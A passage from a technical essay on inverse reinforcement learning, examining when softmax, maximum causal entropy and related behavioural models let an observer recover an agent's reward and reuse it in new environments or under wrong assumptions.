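With a uniform default, this is the ordinary softmax. For the earlier three-option agent with β = 1, moving from a random choice to probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% raises the average reward by 0.62 and the penalty by 0.30. Always taking the best option would add another 0.445 to the reward but another 0.80 to the penalty, so the agent does better by keeping its choices random in these proportions.

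This also answers Rawat and Rust's question of why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. In a state with k actions, the entropy of a policy is log k minus its divergence from a uniform default. An entropy bonus and a penalty for deliberation therefore lead to the same behaviour when every state has the same number of actions, but can differ otherwise. In the earlier two-state example, an indifferent agent penalized for deliberation would stay 50% of the time instead of 83.5%, because following its default incurs no penalty in either state.

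The weak point is the assumption that the penalty for decision effort depends only on probabilities. The penalty for always picking the best of three options is (log 3)/β, whether the options are three prices on a shelf or three moves in a difficult chess position. To represent the difference in difficulty, β has to change from problem to problem, and the theory provides no way to calculate the change.

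Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive a related formula from a different kind of effort, that of gathering information. Their agent does not know what the options are worth and decides what to find out before choosing. They show that the agent follows the ordinary softmax if the options seem equivalent to it beforehand. Otherwise, its prior beliefs shift the probabilities towards options that looked attractive from the start. Rawat and Rust point out that this is a model of a single choice. To extend it to sequences, the state would have to include the agent's beliefs, which change as it learns.

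### Tastes that only the agent sees

Economists usually derive the softmax from the hidden shocks in dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust developed from Daniel McFadden's model of single choices. The agent in these models makes no mistakes. A commuter might board the slow train because a friend is on it, which the data don't record. Rawat and Rust explain that economists needed the shocks because an optimal agent generally has one best action in each state, but people in the same recorded state do different things.

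The softmax follows if the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let S = Σ exp(Q(b)) over all the options. The probability density for option a to have a total value of x while every other option falls below x is

exp(Q(a)) · e^(−x) · exp(−S e^(−x))

Integrating over x gives exp(Q(a))/S, which is the softmax with β = 1. The Gumbel distribution is popular largely because it makes this integral easy. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks give no such formula, and they call the assumption that shocks are independent over time restrictive. The assumption would fail, for example, if whatever made a friend take the slow train lasted all week.

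Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows step by step why this model is equivalent to the maximum causal entropy model. If the shocks have a mean of zero and a scale of one, and the entropy weight λ is 1, the expected value of the best option, including its shock, is log Σ exp(Q(a)). This is also the state's value to a maximum causal entropy agent. The same soft Bellman equation therefore determines both agents' Q-functions, and the same reward leads to the same policy.

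The two models agree because an agent with hidden tastes takes a poor option only when that option's shock is large. On average, the shock of the chosen action is −log π(a|s). For the three-option agent, the shock averages 0.36 when it takes the first option and 2.30 when it takes the third. Adding the options' rewards of 0 and −1.95 gives a total of about 0.36 in both cases. Averaging −log π over the agent's choices gives the entropy of its policy, so the entropy bonus equals the average hidden reward from these shocks.

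A record of states and actions therefore cannot distinguish an agent that errs because thinking takes effort from an optimal agent with unobserved tastes, at least when every state has the same number of actions. The two agents need different help. Suppose an assistant offers to take the first option every time. The agent that errs currently earns −0.445 per choice on average and loses another 0.30 to the effort of thinking, so the assistant would make it better off by 0.74 per choice. The agent with unobserved tastes currently gets 0.36 per choice, including its taste shocks, and would get 0 from always taking the first option, so the assistant would make it worse off. The inferred reward gaps are the same for both agents, but they omit part of what the agent with unobserved tastes wants.

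Giving agents more time to think might distinguish the two explanations, because it should change an agent's choices if deliberation takes effort, but not if the agent already knows exactly what it wants.

### If the default or the noise is unknown

The argument from costly deliberation weakens the identification results, which took the default policy to be uniform. Solving Ortega and Braun's formula for the reward in a single choice gives

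R(a) − R(b) = λ log( π(a)/π(b) ) − λ log( p0(a)/p0(b) )

The table shows the rewards an observer would infer from choice probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% under four assumptions about the default, with λ = 1 and the first option's reward set to zero.

| Assumed default policy | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | −0.56 | −1.25 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
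| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.42 | 0.83 |

If the default equals the observed policy, a reward of zero again explains all the behaviour, because the agent acts out of habit and has no reason to deviate. This also holds for sequences, since an agent with zero reward follows its default in every state. A default of 80%, 15% and 5% reverses the ranking, so the agent values most the option it takes least often. Any reward fits the observed behaviour under some default.

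An observer can use the softmax rule to rule out a reward of zero only if they know the agent's default. If deliberation becomes easier while the default and the reward stay the same, the odds between any two options shift towards the one with the higher reward. An observer who sees the agent both hurried and unhurried could use this shift to separate the default from the reward, provided that hurrying affects only how hard it is to deliberate.

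A similar problem arises when the distribution of the noise is unknown. In quantal response equilibrium, a model economists use to study games, each player responds to the others' behaviour as if random shocks had altered the payoffs. The model often fits laboratory data much better than the standard theory of perfectly rational players. However, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that in any finite game the model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, so a good fit can be no evidence for it. The result holds even if the shocks must average zero and be independent across actions, as long as their distributions can differ between actions.

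Their proof also covers a single agent choosing alone, and a version of their construction shows how. Suppose an agent takes option A 70% of the time and option B 30%. Let A's shock be 1.5 with probability 70% and −3.5 otherwise, which averages zero, and give B no shock. The agent then takes A 70% of the time whether the two options are equally good, A is worse by 1.4, or A is better by 3.4. An observer of these choices therefore learns something about the shocks but almost nothing about the rewards.

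If the shocks are independent and have the same distribution for every action, the option chosen more often is always the better one, but how much better it is depends on the distribution. The commuter who boards the slow train once in 246 visits values the fast train 5.5 more than the slow one if the shocks are Gumbel, but about 4.8 more if they are normal with the same variance. The smaller difference would make the fast train worth less than a bus from North station.

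Haile and colleagues also cite Steven Berry's converse result that, for any given distribution of shocks, one can find utilities that reproduce any given choice probabilities. In a laboratory game the experimenter knows the payoffs, so the softmax has only one free parameter and can fail to fit the observed choices. In reward inference the payoffs are free parameters too, so a perfect fit to one choice distribution is no evidence for the softmax.

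Testing the model requires some assumption about what stays the same between situations. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) compares people's behaviour across a series of related games without assuming a particular noise distribution. It rejects the model for the pooled data but cannot reject it for more than half of the individual subjects. The individual results give only limited support, because a subject may have made too few choices for the test to reject the model.

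### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom has a well-known problem when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a traveller likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. A blue bus is then added that is identical to the red one except for its colour. Under the axiom, the odds between driving and the red bus must stay even, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so the softmax predicts a third for each. The predicted share for driving therefore falls from 50% to 33%, even though the new option differs from an existing one only in colour.

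A real traveller would more plausibly keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. An observer who assumed the softmax rule would conclude that driving is worth 0.69 more than either bus, although the traveller likes them all equally.

In sequences, the way the observer counts later options also affects what the maximum causal entropy model predicts about earlier decisions. The commuter in the running example takes the south line 46% of the time, partly because North station has two equally good buses. If the observer listed those buses as one option, the model would predict 61%. Listing them separately gives North station a higher value, which reflects real flexibility only if the buses differ in some way the commuter cares about. Otherwise, it is double counting.

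The Boltzmann-rational model behaves differently here. Suppose an agent can reach a destination directly or through a junction with two continuations, and all three routes are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the direct route half the time, while a maximum causal entropy agent with no discounting takes it a third of the time. Rawat and Rust count the Boltzmann result as a bias in favour of routes with fewer branches, but it is correct if the two continuations are a red bus and a blue bus that differ only in colour.

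Each derivation can be repaired in its own way. If the shocks are hidden tastes, two identical buses should share the same shock, and the prediction becomes 50% for driving and 25% for each bus. If the agent has limited capacity to deliberate, a default with those probabilities gives the same result. Matějka and McKay's inattentive agent treats duplicates as a single option. LESS, a model designed for robots that learn from people, gives less weight to options that resemble others. I think these repairs answer the objection to noisy choice in general, but they require the observer to know which options the agent regards as the same. Behaviour alone may not reveal this, since the same percentages also fit an ordinary softmax in which the traveller prefers driving to either bus.

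### Knowing exactly how bad a mistake would be

An agent can act well without knowing what its alternatives are worth. For example, a commuter can learn to take the south line without estimating how much worse the north line is. A Boltzmann-rational commuter needs that estimate, because how often they choose a worse option depends on exactly how much worse it is, even if they rarely choose it.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) classifies the Boltzmann agent as having the same unlimited capacity for decisions as the perfectly optimal agent, with the softmax applied on top of optimal Q-values. The costly-deliberation model has a similar problem. Finding the best trade-off between reward and thinking is at least as hard as finding the best action, but the model does not penalize the agent for the thinking this takes.

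One reply is that the formula describes only how often an agent chooses each action, not how it decides. Haile and colleagues mention that a shock may be an error in calculating an option's value. An agent that estimates each Q-value with independent Gumbel errors and takes the highest estimate would follow the Boltzmann rule without knowing the exact values. But its errors would need to have the same spread for every action and be centred on the true value. An agent that plans only two steps ahead makes larger errors about actions with distant consequences, and always in the same direction.

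*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) offers a better reply. Its agent applies the softmax to its own estimates of the Q-values, which improve with experience. The total error in a state must grow more slowly than the number of visits, so that the average error shrinks to zero. With a single state, an observer can then match a softmax to the agent's choice frequencies so far, and the average error of the inferred rewards also shrinks.

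Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study an agent that only has to learn to act well, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed action goes to zero. An observer can find this agent's best action by copying what it last did. But for every method of inferring the rewards themselves, there is some agent of this kind for which the average error does not shrink. The exact-values objection is therefore hard to dismiss as a point about psychology, because inferring the sizes of the rewards requires an agent whose mistakes reflect those sizes, and learning to act well does not guarantee this.

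### Giving each limit its own parameter

Jarrett and colleagues model several human limits with separate parameters, in a method they call inverse bounded rational control. One parameter sets the penalty for departing from a default policy, as in Ortega and Braun's model. Another sets how far the agent's model of the world can deviate from neutral knowledge towards optimism or pessimism. A third sets how readily the agent changes its beliefs in response to new evidence. The agent still chooses by a softmax, but the Q-values inside it depend on the agent's beliefs and penalties.

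An experiment tested the method on simulated doctors who decide when to stop testing a patient and make a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. One doctor is too optimistic about what the tests show, while another reads the evidence correctly but stops too early. Both diagnose the disease after two positive tests, while an unbiased doctor waits for three.

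Conventional reward inference assumes that the doctors are rational, so it attributes the behavior of both to caring less about mistakes than they do. It estimates the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.70 times the benefit of a correct one for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 times for the other. The true ratio is 3.60, and the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish the doctors. Inverse bounded rational control does distinguish them, but Jarrett and colleagues supplied the true reward and uniform defaults, so the method had to infer only the doctors' limits.

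Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to real records from 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knows the clinicians' true reward, so they assumed that each brain scan lowers it by 1 and that reaching 90% certainty adds 2.5. Under that assumption, clinicians appeared less optimistic when diagnosing patients over 75 or those with a genetic risk factor. Jarrett and colleagues call such results an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about how clinicians actually think. The same records could point to different biases under a different assumed reward, and a general no-free-lunch theorem rules out inferring both an agent's reward and its limits from behaviour alone.

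## Proofs about new environments: when the recovered reward can be reused

When an agent's circumstances change, it matters which of the compatible rewards the observer picked, even if the agent follows the softmax rule exactly and the observer knows λ.

In the original environment, the maximum causal entropy agent stays in s1 20% of the time and goes to s2 80% of the time, then remains in s2 for ever. The new environment differs only in that s2 sends the agent back to s1 after one step. Each row of the table shows a reward that fits the original 80%, along with the behaviour it predicts in the new environment.

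| Staying in s1 | Going to s2 | Each step in s2 | Goes before the change | Goes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.61 | −0.22 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| −1.61 | −9.22 | 1 | 80% | 0.5% |
| −1.59 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 82% |
| 0 | 15.87 | 0 | 80% | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.76 | 80% | 65% |

The reward in the top row, the logarithm of the observed policy, gives every state a value of zero whatever the transitions are. An observer who uses it therefore always predicts the old behaviour and has in effect copied the policy. If going earns −9.22, the agent originally goes only because it then collects 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 9 when it leaves s1. After the change it collects 1 for only a single step in s2, which is worth 0.9, so it almost never goes.

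Suppose the true value is −9.22 but an assistant plans with the top row instead. In the original environment the mistake is harmless, because both rewards favour going at once. In the new environment, the assistant would send the agent to s2 at every opportunity, for a total of −43.8, whereas staying put would give −16.1.

These two rewards differ by potential shaping, which shouldn't affect preferences in any environment if it is applied to every move between states. Under the shaped reward, the new move from s2 back to s1 would have to earn 10. The agent never made that move before, so the observer has no evidence about it and gives it the same reward of 1 as every other step in s2.

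### How wrong a reused reward can be

Skalse and Abate use the STARC ("standardised reward comparison") distance to measure how far apart two rewards are in a given environment. We first apply potential shaping and next-state redistribution to each reward to make its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as small as possible. We then divide each resulting reward by its norm, so that doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two normalised rewards.

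Two rewards rank all policies identically at a distance of 0 and in exactly the opposite order at a distance of 1. For the agent whose three options earn 0, −1.25 and −1.95, raising the second option's reward to −0.5 gives a distance of 0.22 between the old and new rewards.

The distance also limits the harm from using a wrong reward. Suppose an observer moves an agent from one policy to another because the inferred reward favours the switch. Skalse and Abate prove that the agent's worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between its best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

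Their Theorems 52 and 53 apply this to a change in the transitions, for any behavioural model that next-state redistribution does not affect. These include the optimality, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. If the transitions change in even one state, rewards that fit the old behaviour can have different optimal policies in the new environment. Whatever policy the observer saw, the distance between two such rewards can reach 1. Theorems 54 and 55 give the same results for a change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

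The size of the change doesn't matter, because the compatible rewards can be arbitrarily large. For the bus that is on time half the days, the average reward of 5 could come from 1,010 for arriving on time and −1,000 for arriving late, or the other way round. If the bus starts to arrive on time on 51% of days, the average becomes 25.1 in the first case and −15.1 in the second.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose we add 9,000 to the commuter's reward for riding the south line and subtract 10,000 for leaving South station. With γ = 0.9 the two cancel exactly. With γ = 0.89 the trip south gains 100, and with γ = 0.91 it loses 100. Either amount is much larger than the difference between the trains and the buses.

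Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can also become exact opposites in a new environment, even if neither contains large numbers. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, an agent walks on a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward gives 1 for all three landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right, and if each gives the same values with the signs reversed for steps to the left, the two rewards fit the same behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always lands where it aims, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

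These theorems describe the worst pair of rewards in the compatible set. They don't show that a typical inferred reward fails this badly, and 2,010 is an implausible value for a commuter to place on punctuality. If each arrival earns between 0 and 10, the improvement from 50% to 51% changes the average by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate point out that a more probabilistic analysis could consider only the ambiguity among simple or sparse rewards, if the true reward is probably of that kind and the algorithm looks for one. I'd therefore worry less about small changes than the theorems suggest. I'd still worry about large changes, because the predictions in the two-state table run from 0.5% to 99.98% even though no reward there is bigger than 16.

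### Watching the same reward in two environments

One remedy is more data of a different kind. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward whose transitions or discount factors differ. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the equations leave no other freedom.

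*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that is easy to check. It uses a matrix with one row of blocks, [I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ], for each action a, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

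The two versions of the two-state example satisfy the condition. Suppose the agent goes 80% of the time when s2 is permanent and 40% of the time when s2 sends it back. Only one reward fits both rates, up to a constant. Under that reward, going earns 1.70 less than staying, and each step in s2 earns 1.95 more than staying.

Policies for two discount factors can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the transitions are the same. Rolland and colleagues show that this works exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank n − 1. Cao and colleagues tested the approach on a random environment with ten states and five actions. From the policy for γ = 0.95 alone, their procedure found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to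 a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

The two environments also have to differ enough for the inferred reward to be stable. Suppose the top row of the two-state table is the true reward, so the agent stays 20% of the time under any discount factor, but the observer estimates 21% under the second one. The inferred reward for going, which should be −0.22, is then −0.35 if the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and −4.74 if they are 0.9 and 0.89.

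The method requires λ to be the same in both environments or known in each. Suppose the same agent finds the new environment confusing and has λ = 2 there. It then goes 63% of the time when s2 sends it back. An observer who assumes λ = 1 throughout would infer a reward of −1.80 for going and −1.61 for staying, and so rank the two in the wrong order.

The assumption of a shared reward is also hard to satisfy. One person rarely has two discount factors, so the observer would probably have to compare a patient person with an impatient one and assume that both have the same reward.

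Some rewards can't be recovered no matter how many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A commuter who hates rain and one who loves it can behave identically, because neither can affect the weather. Their difference matters only if the new environment gives them some control over how much rain they face, for example through a job offer in a drier city. For such cases, Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for finding an optimal policy in a particular third environment, which doesn't require recovering the whole reward.

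### Fixed deadlines and rewards for states

An observer with a single environment must instead assume something about the reward, for example that it stays the same up to a known deadline. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied this case for maximum-entropy agents in deterministic environments and proved the result that Cao and colleagues extended. In this setting, the probability that the agent follows a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Its behaviour therefore reveals the total for every path from the same starting point, up to a constant. The observer must then split these totals into rewards for single steps.

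If the two-state agent starts in s1, has two steps and doesn't discount, it can stay twice, stay and then go, or go and then spend a step in s2. The difference between the first two total rewards is the reward for staying minus the reward for going, and the difference between the last two is the reward for staying minus the reward for a step in s2. So two steps are enough to determine all three rewards up to a constant.

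Kim and colleagues prove a more general result using a graph of the environment's state–action pairs, with arrows showing which pairs can follow which. When the agent can get from every pair to every other, the reward can be identified with a long enough deadline if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is guarantees this, so they advise neuroscientists who want to learn what a mouse values in a maze to allow it to stay in place.

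The result depends on the agent's control over where it goes. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a random state. An agent that gets 10 extra reward in one of the states behaves the same as one that doesn't, because neither can change its chance of getting there. The proof also assumes that the agent plans for the deadline from the first step. Someone who ignores a deadline until the last minute would produce different path frequencies, and the observer would misread the difference as a matter of preference.

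If we instead assume that the reward depends only on the state, only the bottom row of the two-state table remains, and the prediction is 65%. Rolland and colleagues note that, if such a reward exists, it can be identified from one agent under the same condition that lets a general reward be identified from two discount factors.

Justin Fu and colleagues used this idea in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from an imitator's. The classifier scores each step with g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), in the hope that g will capture the reward and h the shaping. Kang shows that even perfect training only makes the whole score equal to log π(a|s), which an observer could get by counting the agent's choices. The method cannot separate g from h, and the original ambiguity remains, unless the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic,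 the environment is suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. People's rewards often depend on more than the state, since a commuter may dislike a crowded train whatever station it leads to.

### An action with a known reward

The economists' convention of fixing one action's reward identifies the true reward if the observer really knows what that action, called the anchor, earns in every state. Kang sets out the proof, which is due to Magnac and Thesmar. If a₀ is the anchor action, the formula for the reward rearranges to

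V(s) = R(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀]

V is the only unknown on the right. Because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Given V, the observer can compute the reward of every other action from its choice probability.

For instance, suppose the two-state agent gets a reward of 0 for going and for each step in s2. Then V(s2) = 0 and V(s1) = −log 0.8 = 0.22, so the reward for staying is log 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.22 = −1.59.

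Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right in the original environment, but in a new one the choice of anchor can change the model's predictions. If s2 earns 0 and the observer also assigns a reward of 0 to going, the model predicts that the agent will go 82% of the time after the change. If the observer assigns 0 to staying instead, the prediction is 99.98%. So these predictions are justified only if the anchor's value is true of the agent. In Rust's engine model, the anchor is replacement, and the cost of a new engine is given. An observer who knows that cost in dollars also needs to know λ in dollars, and λ must stay the same in the new environment.

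### Assuming that the reward is simple

If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is worse, because the observer can choose a separate value for every state at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the choice by looking for simple rewards. In one version, they look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as some constant reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

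The other version assumes that the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of a few features that the observer doesn't know in advance. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier approximation. In their simulated gridworlds, both versions gave rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

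Both versions assume that λ is known and constant, and that the agent's reward is simple. If someone's tastes drift a little every day, the first version will still return the fewest abrupt changes that fit. More than one reward may also have the minimum number of changes, and the algorithm returns just one of them.

### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can set up environments will learn much more from some than from others. Making s2 send the agent back separates the top two rows of the two-state table almost at once, since one predicts 80% and the other 0.5%.

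*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. Each round, the method collects demonstrations in one environment from a fixed list. It first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the agent's policy in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

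They prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of the list's length. For environments not on the list, the same rate holds apart from an error that more data cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

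The guarantee assumes that the agent has the same reward in every environment, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the observer knows, and that the observer knows how noisy the agent is. Villin and colleagues show that if the agent departs from this model, for example because the observer has the wrong β, the results still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the agent is. This is reassuring for small departures, but an experimenter who picks unusual environments because they are informative may also be picking ones in which people are more confused than usual.

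### If the agent's beliefs are unknown

All these methods assume that the agent knows how its environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops that assumption and simplifies the rest of the problem. The agent is perfectly optimal given its beliefs, the observer sees its utility directly, and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in other environments.

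Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Then every patient starts taking another drug that gives them that blood pressure. The system has never seen how the other 60% respond in that condition, so its past behaviour is consistent with different beliefs about them. Under one set of beliefs, B would now work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%, so the system would choose B. Under another, B would work for 40% and A for 80%, so it would choose A, even though its goal is the same.

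Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. In the example, the observer can rule out treatment A only if B would still do better when every unfamiliar patient responds badly to B and well to A. In that worst case, B works for only 40% of patients and A works for 80%, so the observer can't rule A out. If the success rates were the same but more than two-thirds of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, B would still do better in the worst case, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose it.

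## Proofs about wrong assumptions: how errors in the behavioural model reach the reward

The identification proofs assume the agent follows the observer's behavioural model exactly. Real agents don't, so an observer needs to know how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

Skalse and Abate describe the problem with two rules. The observer assumes that an agent with reward R follows the policy f(R), but the agent really follows g(R). The observer therefore infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Some uses only need R′ to have the same optimal policies as R, while others need it to rank all policies in the same order. Write R′ ~ R when R′ meets the chosen standard. Then f is robust to g if, for all rewards R and R′,

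f(R′) = g(R) implies R′ ~ R

f(R′) = f(R) implies R′ ~ R

and if f can produce every policy that g can, and the two rules are not identical. The second line means that the observer would succeed if the model were right. Without it, f could count as robust just because g happened to avoid the cases where f fails.

Under this definition, a wrong model is harmless exactly when the agent acts as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. For each reward R, let t(R) be a reward for which f produces the agent's actual policy, so that g(R) = f(t(R)). If f is robust to g, then t(R) ~ R. Conversely, suppose that t(R) ~ R for every R. The observer infers a reward R′ with f(R′) = f(t(R)), so R′ ~ t(R) ~ R.

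### Finding the best actions

An observer who only wants the optimal policies can get a lot wrong. Theorem 56 covers an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and an agent that takes every action with positive probability. The observer recovers the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state and for every reward the agent might have,

the actions with the highest π(a|s) are exactly the actions with the highest Q*(s,a).

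The condition is necessary because a Boltzmann observer always infers that the most frequent action is the best one. It is sufficient because any policy with positive probabilities is the softmax of some Q-function, and some reward produces that Q-function, so the observer can always find a reward that fits the policy.

The theorem also holds with any other assumed rule in place of the exponential, provided the rule gives the best actions the highest probability and can produce every policy with positive probabilities. The exact shape of the noise therefore doesn't matter for finding the best actions.

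The table shows five agents, each choosing among three options with rewards of 0, −1.25 and −1.95. In each case the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and sets the first option's reward to zero.

| How the agent chooses | Choice frequencies | Inferred rewards | Best option right? | Full ranking right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0, −1.25, −1.95 | Yes | Yes |
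| Softmax with β = 2 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 0, −2.51, −3.89 | Yes | Yes |
| Best option 70% of the time, otherwise at random | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0, −2.08, −2.08 | Yes | No |
| First option it finds that earns over −1.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0, 0, far lower | No | No |
| Softmax with a default policy of 10%, 10%, 80% | 41%, 12%, 47% | 0, −1.25, 0.13 | No | No |

The distracted agent in the third row meets the Theorem 56 condition because its lapses of attention don't depend on the options, so it still chooses the best option most often. Simon's satisficer fails because it accepts the second option as readily as the first. The agent in the last row fails because its habit outweighs its preferences.

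The maximum causal entropy commuter also fails. They take the better south line only 46% of the time, so a Boltzmann observer would wrongly recommend going north. Swapping the two models can produce the opposite mistake. If the fast train earned only 4.8, a Boltzmann commuter would take the south line 45.5% of the time. An observer who knew the other rewards but assumed maximum causal entropy would infer from this that the fast train earns 5.49, and would wrongly recommend going south.

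Planning around one's own mistakes is sensible for a limited agent, but it is enough to violate the condition. Skalse and Abate found no similarly intuitive condition for recovering the optimal policies when the observer assumes maximum causal entropy.

The optimality model tolerates no error (Theorem 58). Only the version in which the agent uses every optimal action reveals the full set of optimal policies, and this version produces the same behaviour for all rewards with the same optimal policies. Replacing R with an equivalent reward t(R) therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the only harmless g is f itself. Under this model, the distracted agent would seem to find all three options equally good.

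This is a clear but limited advantage for the noisy models. The guarantee covers only the environment where the observer watched the agent. In that environment, an agent that meets the Theorem 56 condition has already shown the observer an optimal policy, which is to take the agent's most frequent action in each state. The observer could copy that policy without inferring a reward. An observer who assumed optimality could also discard all but the most frequent actions and reach the same answer.

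### Recovering the full ranking

To rank every policy correctly, the observer needs the sizes of the reward gaps, and the noisy models allow much less error here. Shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking but don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy. The only other change that preserves it is multiplying the reward by a positive number, which has the same effect as changing β. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β therefore still ranks policies correctly, but one who is wrong about Boltzmann rationality itself does not (Theorem 57). The same holds for maximum causal entropy and its weight λ (Theorem 59).

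The agent's β may depend on its reward, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose someone makes one decision each morning, with β = 2, and another each evening, when they are tired and β = 1. The better option is worth 1 more than the alternative in the morning and 1.5 more in the evening. The person chooses it 88% of the time in the morning and 82% in the evening. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 2 and 1.5. The observer identifies the better option in both decisions but wrongly concludes that the morning decision matters more. If an assistant using this reward could secure the better option in only one of the two decisions, it would choose the morning one, and the person would lose 1.5 instead of 1.

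Continuous models, in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, naturally tolerate a wrong noise level. If such a model ignored the scale of the reward, R and cR would give the same policy for every positive c. As c shrinks to zero, cR approaches a reward of zero, so the policy for R would have to equal the policy for zero. Every reward would then produce the same behaviour. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale. The ranking of policies doesn't depend on scale, so an error that only changes the apparent scale does no harm.

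Skalse and Abate also derive what happens if the observer accepts a small error in the ranking, measured by the STARC distance. The error stays within this tolerance only if the agent acts exactly as the model predicts for a reward close to the true one. For a tolerance of 0.1, that reward can differ from the true one by up to about 20% of its size, after removing everything that shaping and redistribution could account for. If the tolerance is small enough, the optimality model is still not robust to any misspecification, except when there is one state with two actions.

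### A wrong discount factor or wrong transitions

The observer must also assume how patient the agent is and how it thinks the world works. Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.6, so waiting is worth 0.9 to them and they slightly prefer the immediate reward. An observer who knows β and the immediate reward, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, infers that the later reward is worth only 1.0. An assistant that uses this estimate with a discount factor of 0.9 would take the immediate reward, although waiting would be worth 1.35 at that discount factor.

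A small error does little harm in this example. If the person's discount factor were 0.89, the observer would infer 1.48 instead of 1.5. But Skalse and Abate prove that even tiny errors are not safe in general. Theorem 63 covers a wrong discount factor, provided that actions affect the next state somewhere, and Theorem 62 covers wrong transitions, even if they are wrong in only one state. In both cases, some reward that fits the behaviour has the wrong optimal policies.

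The proofs use the earlier results about new environments. Let γ₁ be the discount factor the observer assumes, γ₂ the one the agent uses, and γ₃ the one we use to judge the inferred reward. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them. If γ₃ differs from γ₂, agents with different optimal policies under γ₃ can behave identically, so the observer cannot distinguish them. If γ₃ differs from γ₁, the rewards that fit the observer's model have different optimal policies under γ₃. The argument for transitions is the same.

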